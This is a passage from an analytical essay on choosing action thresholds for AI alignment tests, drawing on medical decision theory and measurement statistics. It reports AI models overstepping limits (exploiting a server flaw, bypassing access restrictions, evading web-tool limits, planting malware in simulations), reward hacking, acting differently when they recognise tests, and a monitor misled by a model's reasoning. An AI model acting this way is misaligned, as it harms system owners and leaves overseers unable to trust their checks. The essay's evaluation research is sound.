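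OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures, and a test built from a known failure predicts that failure much better than it predicts new ones.

Anthropic's tests had a similar gap. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the four cybersecurity incidents. It had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

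Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, these on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Evaluators can use cases like these to decide which behaviours to test for, but to calculate rates they would need a count of all the tasks in which Claude had live access and could have done the same.

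### What a staged scenario measures

A stress test measures a conditional rate, meaning how often the model misbehaves in the situation the evaluator has staged. The rate in ordinary use is this conditional rate multiplied by how often the situation arises.

Severely harmful actions can be extremely rare across recorded runs yet common in a simulation of the situation where they occurred. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Those four consisted of seven test runs, or about one run in 70 million. Yet when Anthropic simulated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment,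 and warns that its automated auditor, which tries to provoke the behaviour, probably raises the simulated rates.

Suppose a model has a conditional rate of 33% and handles ten million tasks a day. It will do serious harm about three times a day if one task in a million creates the situation, and 3,300 times a day if one in a thousand does. Further testing within the scenario can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so the developer needs data on how people use the model.

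A staged test can show that a model can and will engage in a behaviour under some conditions, but not that the behaviour is common. Critics sometimes conclude that such results prove little. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised this issue about a scenario in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Both points are reasonable. Anthropic describes its case studies as concrete anchor points for abstract threats. Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they know what to look for elsewhere.

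Random samples of real use, by contrast, can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the rate for the oversampling. But old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a new model's worst behaviour, particularly if the new model has tools that the old one lacked. Developers therefore need staged tests for rare, severe failures and samples of real use for common ones, and shouldn't apply the same percentage limit to both.

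### When the model recognises the test

A staged test is also a poor guide if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. OpenAI says that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests already use real traffic and don't have this problem, so the figures don't describe every test in use.

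A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In its reasoning on ordinary coding and mathematics tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned that its alignment was being evaluated, even though nearly all of those tests were recognisable. It mentioned this in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) and 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that the model reasoned about the oversight process, such as how its work would be graded, in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

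Recognising a test seems to make some models behave better and others worse, so evaluators cannot assume that the test score is a lower limit. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less once it had labelled the scenario as a benchmark. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, recognition seems to have had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test may overstate how harmfully they would behave towards real systems. But Claude Mythos 5 had said the same thing during its real incident, when it was wrong. A model that permits itself to do harm in simulations is therefore safe only if it can reliably tell simulations from real systems.

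Evaluators can partly measure the effect by changing the clues and rerunning the model. Anthropic did this with a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, believing it was part of the exercise. When replayed from key points in the unedited transcript, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business brought the rate to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A small difference in how clearly the instructions set the limits would therefore have changed this model's score far more than making the test more realistic.

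### Traits that matter before harm is visible

Waiting for a proven link between a score and harm is sensible for mild flattery, because developers can study it in millions of conversations and correct it later. Waiting is a bad policy for traits whose first harm could be irreversible. Successful deception also leaves little evidence, so a model with no recorded incidents may be honest or may be good at deceiving.

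One of Anthropic's monitors failed in roughly this way. It would have flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who used the first figure to judge how much harm the trait was causing would have concluded that it was causing hardly any.

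Mythos 5 also shows how a small warning can precede a serious incident. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The second left out some early training exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later comparison, a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The original difference was too small for any reasonable action threshold to catch, but the missing exercises were a reason to investigate further regardless of the score.

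To justify acting early, developers need some evidence that a trait leads to harm, as doctors have for blood pressure. The trait with the best evidence so far is probably reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score without doing the work. Anthropic tested nine models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This result comes from only one model with an artificially strong form of the trait, and it doesn't show how much reward hacking is too much. Still, it gives developers a reason to treat frequent cheating on harmless coding tasks as a risk factor for more harmful behavior.

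Suppressing an early sign of harm may not prevent the harm. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress them. Researchers tested two of these drugs in a large trial and stopped it early in 1989. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more patients taking them had died than those given a placebo. Similarly, training a model until it no longer mentions cheating in its reasoning could remove the sign without stopping the cheating. After treating an early sign, developers should check for improvement on a measure they did not train on.

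Early action can also target exposure instead of the model. In October, Anthropic reported the unintended actions on real websites and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It still cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting access did not require estimating how often Claude would misbehave in future, and users could still use the model while Anthropic investigated.

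## Cut-offs based on the costs of acting and of not acting

Anthropic could cut web access on fairly weak evidence because an unnecessary cut would have done it little harm. Withdrawing a model that millions of people rely on would take much stronger evidence. Doctors reason the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. In 1975 two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this reasoning into a formula.

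### The threshold probability

Suppose a developer thinks that a model has a serious problem with probability p, and has to choose between retraining it and releasing it. Retraining is a mistake if the model is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Releasing is a mistake if the model has the problem, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. The two are equal when p reaches the threshold probability:

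p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Retraining is better when the probability of a problem is above p*. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the developer doesn't have to put a dollar value on either. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, p* is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. A developer who won't act until a problem is more likely than not is treating a needless retraining as at least as bad as releasing a dangerous model.

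*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer wrote the formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who is well and B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill. The result is the same, but using B makes it clear that a miss loses only the benefit treatment would have brought. Suppose that releasing a model with the problem does 20 units of harm and retraining costs one unit. If retraining always works, B is 19 units and p* is 5%. If it works half the time, B is nine units and p* is 10%. If it only hides the problem, it has no benefit, and no probability is high enough to justify retraining.

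Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. When a doctor diagnoses a new blood clot in someone who has had one before, the diagnosis is the bad outcome that blood thinners are supposed to prevent, so the probability of the disease and the harm it does are no longer separate quantities. A developer would make a similar mistake by estimating the probability that a model will cause a serious incident and then reducing the harm assigned to a miss because most flawed models never cause one, which the probability already takes into account.

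Few clinics use the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds are often implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They suspect that some of the gap comes from applying the formula where it doesn't fit, and some from ignoring how patients value the outcomes.

### From a probability to a score

A test gives the developer a score, so the threshold probability has to become a cut-off on the score. The odds that a model has the problem, after the test, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its score. The developer should act when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which means acting when:

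likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The first bracket raises the standard of evidence when problems are rare, and the second lowers it when misses are worse than false alarms. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner, 2007) applies the rule to a blood test for colon cancer. With 300 cancers per 100,000 people, the first bracket is about 332. Even if missing a cancer is 100 times worse than a false alarm, a test result must be at least 3.3 times as common in people with cancer as in people without it to justify acting.

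Now suppose that ordinary models' scores on some test are normally distributed around 0, that the scores of models with a serious problem are normally distributed around 2, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score x is then e^(2x − 2). It equals 1 at a score of 1, halfway between the groups, and each further point multiplies it by about 7.4. If 5% of models have the problem, the first bracket is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and the cut-off works out as:

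cut-off = 1 + ½ × ln(19 ÷ R)

where R is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. This is what happens to 1,000 models, 50 of which have the problem:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold probability | Cut-off score | Problem models caught (of 50) | Sound models flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 2.47 | 16 | 6 |
| 19 times a false alarm | 5% | 1.00 | 42 | 151 |
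| 190 times a false alarm | 0.5% | −0.15 | 49 | 532 |

The middle row also has the highest Youden's index. That index ignores costs and base rates, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that using it amounts to assuming a cost ratio that depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the ratio is 19 to 1.

If a miss really is 190 times worse than a false alarm, the bottom row's cut-off of −0.15 does the least harm of the three, even though it looks absurd to flag models that score below the ordinary average. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total would be about 680 units at −0.15, 1,700 at 1.00 and 6,500 at 2.47. Retraining all 1,000 models without testing them would total 950. People who find the bottom row unacceptable probably think that false alarms are worse than that ratio implies, or have a less burdensome response in mind than retraining.

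A tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the cut-off by 1.15 points here, but would move it less with a better test. If the problem models were centred at 4 instead of 2, the three cut-offs would be 2.74, 2.00 and 1.42, and even the lowest would flag only 8% of sound models while catching more than 99% of problem models. Improving the test therefore makes disagreement about costs less important, and may be easier than settling the disagreement.

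The calculation depends on how both groups score. If evaluators take the problem models' scores from model organisms, and those organisms' faults are unusually easy to detect, the test will miss more real problems than the table indicates.

The cost ratio also determines how much testing a developer needs before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often, the regulator would need 915 test prompts without a harmful answer before approving the release. If the unsafe model's rate were 0.01%, and the acceptable one's still half that, the regulator would need 92,097. A regulator who started from a 5% chance that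 the model was unsafe would need only about 330 prompts at the 1% rate.

### A cut-off for child safety

Many people choose cut-offs without ever stating a cost ratio. Van der Put, Hermanns and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*, studied 491 families in Rotterdam who were starting family support. Support workers filled in a risk questionnaire for each family, and the researchers checked whether anyone reported the family for child maltreatment in the next six months. There were reports about 21 of the families, or 4.3%. An improved version of the questionnaire sorts families into four levels of risk, which allows three possible cut-offs for sending a family for further assessment. These are the errors per 1,000 families:

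| Families to assess | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk or above | 587 | 2 |
| High risk or above | 88 | 20 |
| Very high risk only | 26 | 29 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to moderate prevents 18 misses and adds 499 false alarms. This is worth doing only if a miss is more than 499 ÷ 18, or about 28, times as bad as a false alarm. By the same method, the high cut-off, which is the middle of the three, is better than the highest one if a miss is more than about seven times as bad. The middle cut-off is therefore best for anyone who considers a miss between about 7 and 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

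Van der Put and colleagues write that misses have more serious consequences than false alarms and that it is important to minimise them. They nevertheless prefer the middle cut-off, because the lowest one would wrongly flag 59% of families. These two positions are consistent if they think a miss is, say, ten times worse than a false alarm. Someone who thinks that leaving an abused child without help is 50 times worse than an unnecessary assessment should choose the lowest cut-off, and nobody can tell from the data which of them is right.

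The figure of 28 is uncertain, partly because the 18 misses per 1,000 represent only nine families. Van der Put and colleagues also cite a Dutch national study of child maltreatment, which estimated that only around 20% of cases reach the reporting centre, so some of the false alarms were probably real cases that nobody reported. If there had been just one unreported case for every reported one, with similar scores, the break-even ratio would have been about 13. Developers face the same difficulty with unreported incidents after a release.

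### Net benefit and decision curves

When people can't agree on a single cost ratio, they can compare cut-offs across a range of ratios. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a simple way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For each threshold probability, they calculate the net benefit of using a test:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × p* ÷ (1 − p*)

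The last factor is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as correct catches.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold probability of 10%, and so considers missing one nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so in 100 men it finds four of the ten cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. For this doctor, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found, which leaves a net benefit of three cancers per 100 men. Biopsying all 100 men would find all ten cancers, but the 90 unnecessary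 biopsies would cancel them out, making it no better than biopsying nobody.

A decision curve plots this figure for a range of threshold probabilities, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. In this example, the test beats both at thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A doctor with a lower threshold should biopsy everyone, and one with a higher threshold should biopsy no one. Vickers and colleagues stop their graph at 20%, because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. So the same test can be useful for a man with young children and for an older man who dislikes medical procedures, even though they weigh the errors differently.

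For the 1,000 models in the earlier example, the cut-off of 1.00 has a higher net benefit than 2.47 at every threshold probability below about 15%, or whenever a miss is more than about 5.5 times worse than a false alarm. An engineer who thinks a miss is ten times worse and one who thinks it is 100 times worse should therefore both prefer 1.00. A developer who published the whole curve would show readers which disagreements about the relative harm of misses and false alarms change the decision.

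Evaluators still need to know the test's error rates to use decision curves. For whole models, they would have to assume those rates, and the resulting curve could look far more reliable than it is.

### What the errors cost for an AI model

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is the delay of a better model. In the meantime, users rely on an older model or a competitor's, either of which may have worse faults. Some lose something important, such as a correct answer to a medical question. One developer's risk framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accounts for such losses by allowing that a model with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks might still be worth releasing to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers.

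Needless retraining can also make a sound model worse at its work or too cautious to be useful. If it teaches the model to avoid the behaviour only when it recognises a test, the developer can no longer measure the trait. A later miss is then more likely, so part of the harm from that miss should be counted as harm from the false alarm.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next alarm. With the lowest cut-off in the example, only about one flag in 12 is correct, and staff who have investigated ten flagged models and found nothing wrong may not look hard at the eleventh. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but the hundredth does more harm than the first because it makes the test less effective.

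The harm from a miss depends heavily on how long the problem lasts. The hypothetical agent with account access did serious harm 100 times a day. A miss would lead to 700 serious harms if its developer took a week to notice and correct the fault, and 36,500 if that took a year. Developers would probably notice ordinary flattery quickly, but deception may take longer to notice, so the same harm per day could justify a much lower threshold for deception.

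Some harms remain after the developer corrects the fault. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, and an agent that has deleted the only copy of a record can't restore it. But a developer that delays a release can usually still release the model later, though that doesn't make up for the help people missed in the meantime. This is a good reason to give irreversible harms a higher cost ratio than reversible ones of the same size.

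### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has the numbers it needs. Even in medicine, they can be hard to find. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer who is considering having both breasts removed. The psychological and social harms of that operation are hard to quantify.

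AI researchers have tried to estimate costs of this kind, with limited success. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to base common limits for AI misuse on expected harm, calculated as the number of attacks × the chance of success × the damage per attack. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. Many of their other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. There is even less data on the harm that follows from traits such as deception than on these harms, which people do with a model's help.

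*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit for safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. The paper mentions an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. A simpler option is to try a range of cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns a system for allocating donated kidneys, fixed seven ratios in advance. They ran from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to threshold probabilities of 91% and 10%.

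Evaluators can therefore work with moderate uncertainty about the costs. The cut-off in the example depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so a tenfold uncertainty, which is what Anterola and colleagues give for cybercrime, would move it by 1.15 points. That is a large shift, but evaluators can at least report the results at both ends of the range.

The objection is much stronger when the possible harm has no clear limit. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off in the example falls to −4.4, and practically every sound model exceeds it. If a miss is infinitely bad, the threshold probability is zero, and no model could pass because no test can rule out a problem completely. Someone could also argue that delay could do unlimited harm, for example because the delayed model might have helped to stop a pandemic. The formula gives no answer when both harms are infinite.

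A test with this much overlap between good and bad models can't settle a decision with such high stakes, but that doesn't justify blocking every model or ignoring extreme harms. The developer would need a much better test, or some way to limit the damage from a missed problem.

### Working backwards from a cut-off

Every cut-off implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. Normolle and colleagues use this to answer the complaint that experts will never agree on costs. They don't think experts need to agree on a precise figure. It is enough to calculate the ratio implied by the proposed sensitivity, specificity and base rate, and check whether it is "patently absurd".

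Cao, Wei and colleagues (2022) provide an example in *Detecting DSM-5 somatic symptom disorder in general hospitals in China*. The disorder involves excessive worry about physical symptoms, and 34% of their 694 patients had it. The best cut-off by Youden's index was 16, with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. They recommended 13 instead, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 72%, because they thought a missed diagnosis did more harm than a false alarm. The lower cut-off catches about nine more patients and adds about 37 false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. That seems reasonable, but they also write that a false alarm means extra clinical work and does no damage. If they believe that, they should probably have chosen a cut-off below 13.

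The method is less convincing for discovering what people value. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic cell-free circulating microRNAs for breast cancer detection* calculates an implied cost ratio for published blood tests, assuming that researchers balanced the two errors consciously or intuitively. They may instead have copied an earlier cut-off or picked whichever one did best in a small sample. An implied ratio is therefore poor evidence that anyone endorses the values it implies, though it can still be good evidence that a cut-off is unreasonable.

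Published limits for AI models often don't allow even this check. The developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK, and an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The second limit may be stricter because the developer believes dangerous biological advice is worse than lying. Nobody can work out the cost ratio behind either limit without knowing how often sound and unsound models would exceed it.

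### Fixing one error rate in advance

A developer can also avoid estimating costs by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other is. It might require the test to catch 95% of problem models, which in the example puts the cut-off at 0.36 and flags 36% of sound models. This rule needs neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, and it is hard to change afterwards if the developer announces it before testing.

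However, the rule still implies a cost ratio. With a base rate of 5%, a cut-off of 0.36 is best only for someone who thinks a miss is 69 times as bad as a false alarm. With a base rate of 1%, the implied ratio rises to about 360, even though nobody's values have changed. Scientists more commonly limit false alarms to 5%. That puts the cut-off at 1.64, which misses 36% of problem models and implies, at a 5% base rate, that a miss is only about five times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who adopted this convention without considering the ratio it implies would be rather lenient towards dangerous models.

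Fixing an error rate works better when combined with the other methods. Normolle and colleagues recommend first agreeing on the base rate, the cost ratio and the required sensitivity, then calculating the specificity the test needs. If no available test reaches that specificity, the developer learns this before spending money on a trial.

### How far precaution helps

The precautionary principle is a third reply. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This usefully rules out waiting for proof that a trait is harmful, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Someone also still has to compare costs to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

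Safety regulators have applied precaution by setting numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes several. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which deliberately weights the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety.

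A developer can't argue away a ceiling on risk by predicting enormous benefits. But a ceiling is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls such estimates extremely hard to make for AI. It also points out that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so it recommends that such limits inform decisions without determining them until the estimates improve. For AI traits, the most defensible form of precaution is probably to use a high but finite cost ratio for irreversible harms and to avoid treating missing evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

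### Who should set the ratio

Better data would narrow the range of plausible consequences, but someone would still have to judge how many delayed releases are worth accepting to prevent one serious harm. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on diagnostic tests, calls the choice of which error matters more "a clinical decision, not a statistical one". In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued more broadly that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because they have to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing a drug for a deadly impurity should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles.

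In medicine, the patient bears both costs and can often take part in the decision. A doctor can ask him how much he fears cancer and how much he fears the biopsy. With AI models, the costs fall on different people. Suppose a needless delay costs a developer $10 million, and releasing a flawed model does $190 million of damage, of which the developer would bear $10 million in refunds and lost business. The developer's threshold probability is 50% based on its own costs, but it would be 5% if everyone's costs counted equally. Even an honest developer could therefore choose a cut-off that is much too high by considering only its own costs.

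Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to leaving such decisions to the industry. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have subverted democratic processes by taking over life-or-death judgments about acceptable risk. Their paper is about military uses, but the objection applies wherever the people at risk have no say. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that companies already make these judgments implicitly every time they release a model.

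Evaluators change their tests every few months, so no parliament could set a cut-off for every trait on every test. A cost ratio would last longer. A regulator, advised by a panel that included users and other affected people, could set a minimum ratio for each broad type of harm, such as reversible financial loss or death. Evaluators would then calculate the cut-off for each test, and developers could be stricter if they wished. Whoever sets the ratio should publish it before the results come in, because a developer with a finished model and a worrying score has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of false alarms.

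## Measurement error near the cut-off

A regulator who sets a cost ratio and turns it into a limit still has to compare that limit with a measured rate. That rate would change slightly if an evaluator repeated the same test. This error hardly matters when the rate is far from the limit, but it can determine whether a model passes when the rate is close.

### How many transcripts settle a limit

Suppose a developer has to retrain any model with an elicitation rate above 10%, and 12 of a model's 100 transcripts reach the transcript cut-off. If the transcripts are independent, the standard error of the rate is:

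standard error = √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of transcripts]

With 12 flags in 100 transcripts, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way and, with a standard adjustment for small rates, runs from about 7% to 20%. The limit is inside that interval, so we can't yet tell whether the model is over it. With 120 flags in 1,000 transcripts, the interval runs from 10.1% to 14.2%. The model is then over the limit, though the bottom of the interval is only just above it.

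| Transcripts | Flags that leave a 10% limit undecided | The same range as a rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 15 | 5% to 15% |
| 300 | 20 to 40 | 6.7% to 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 82 to 118 | 8.2% to 11.8% |
| 3,000 | 268 to 332 | 8.9% to 11.1% |

Halving the width of this doubtful zone takes about four times as many transcripts. No number of transcripts eliminates it, because a model with a true rate of exactly 10% will score on each side of the cut-off about half the time, however long the test.

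A limit therefore needs a rule for results whose interval includes the limit. With 100 transcripts and a 10% limit, a developer who has to act only when the whole interval is above the limit can have up to 15 flags without acting, while one who has to show that the whole interval is below it can have only four. The better rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a policy that specifies only "10%" leaves the choice to whoever writes up the results.

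Small tests can also be very coarse. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to 72 questions are misaligned. The limit is sensibly placed between 1.4%, which could be noise, and about 8%, where misaligned behaviour becomes noticeable. But if all 72 answers count, four misaligned answers make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so one more misaligned answer can change a checkpoint's classification from safe to dangerous. The interval for five misaligned answers runs from 3% to 15%, or from near the noise level to nearly twice the noticeable level.

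### When 1,000 transcripts are worth 100

These intervals are too narrow if the transcripts resemble one another. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on several edited versions of an ordinary chat dataset and checked whether it became more misaligned. They used Petri, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge, and scored each audit from 1 to 10 for how concerning the model's behaviour was. They ran 1,500 audits on every version of the model, with 100 prompts for each of 15 failure modes. The unmodified model averaged 2.82. The trained versions averaged 2.95 with the full dataset, 3.04 with a random half of it, and 2.94 and 2.91 with data cleaned by two kinds of filter.

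Audits of the same failure mode tend to get similar scores, so the hundredth sycophancy prompt adds much less information than the first. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole failure modes instead of single audits, their intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and none of the trained versions was distinguishable from the unmodified model. The version that averaged 2.91 differed from the unmodified model by 0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.40.

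The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 1,500 audits gave only as much precision as about 140 to 220 independent ones. By the formula for models from the same developer, a correlation of 0.06 to 0.10 within each failure mode is enough to cause this loss. If the developer with 120 flags in 1,000 transcripts lost precision in the same proportion, the interval would widen to about 7% to 20%, as it was with 100 transcripts, and it would again be unclear whether the true rate exceeds the 10% limit. Adding new kinds of scenario would help much more than adding prompts to the existing ones.

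Clustering affects comparisons between versions less. All the versions faced the same prompts, so Chen and colleagues could compare each audit with another version's audit on the same prompt. The version that averaged 2.91 scored 0.12 lower than the one trained on a random half of the data, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25 lower, even after allowing for clustering. A developer can pair audits in the same way to compare a model with its predecessor, but not to compare it with a fixed limit.

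Very large tests have the opposite problem, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant. In a separate multiple-choice test with 200 questions per failure mode, Chen and colleagues found that a change of about half a percentage point could be significant. They therefore counted a failure mode as having emerged only if the increase was significant and larger than the drift that harmless training produced in the same model. Both conditions would be useful in a developer's action threshold.

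### Disagreement between judges

Scoring more transcripts doesn't correct a judge's mistakes, and small mistakes matter most when many scores lie just below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 7, and a model has 94 transcripts that should score 6 and six that should score 8. If the judge scores a tenth of transcripts one point too high, about nine of the 6s become 7s, and the elicitation rate rises from 6% to 15%. The same mistake wouldn't change the rate if the 94 transcripts should have scored 3 or lower.

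The rank correlation of 0.86 between Bloom's judge and human scores comes from only 40 transcripts, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.72 and 0.93. A rank correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference between the two sets of scores. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people do could still correlate perfectly with them, but it would count as a case every transcript that people score 5 or 6.

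Gupta and colleagues also tested the judges' consistency by having each one score 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, especially on transcripts with higher average scores, where the cut-off lies. A consistent judge can still be wrong, though, and the judge that agreed best with people was a different model, Claude Opus 4.1.

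The tested model's behaviour also varies. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scenarios with middling average scores varied the most between runs. This is partly because of the scale, since a scenario can average 1 only if every run scores 1, while one that averages 5.5 might have scores anywhere from 1 to 10. But the variation also means that small differences in a conversation can raise or lower the score in these scenarios, so a single run is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves in them.

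In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same Petri audits of coding agents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for sycophancy, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.63 for harmful compliance (carrying out a harmful request presented as ordinary work). Most of the disagreement involved MiniMax M2.5, which had rank correlations of only 0.60 to 0.73 with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while those two had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with each other. Dropping MiniMax would not necessarily make the scores more accurate, because the other two judges could share a mistake and Slater and colleagues collected no human scores to check them against.

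Judges can agree with each other more than with people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad examples. Its two judges agreed well on which responses were misaligned, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement with human labels was lower, at 0.59 and 0.60. For deception it was 0.44 and 0.36, though on only about 22 responses. The human labels came from one person, who may have made mistakes, and the labelled set had a larger share of hard cases than the full data. But when Domingues and colleagues reweighted an earlier set of labels to match the full data, agreement went down, so the hard cases probably don't explain the gap.

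If the judge's error rates are known and stable, an evaluator can use them to correct the overall rate, but still won't know which transcripts near the cut-off have the wrong score.

### Moving the transcript cut-off

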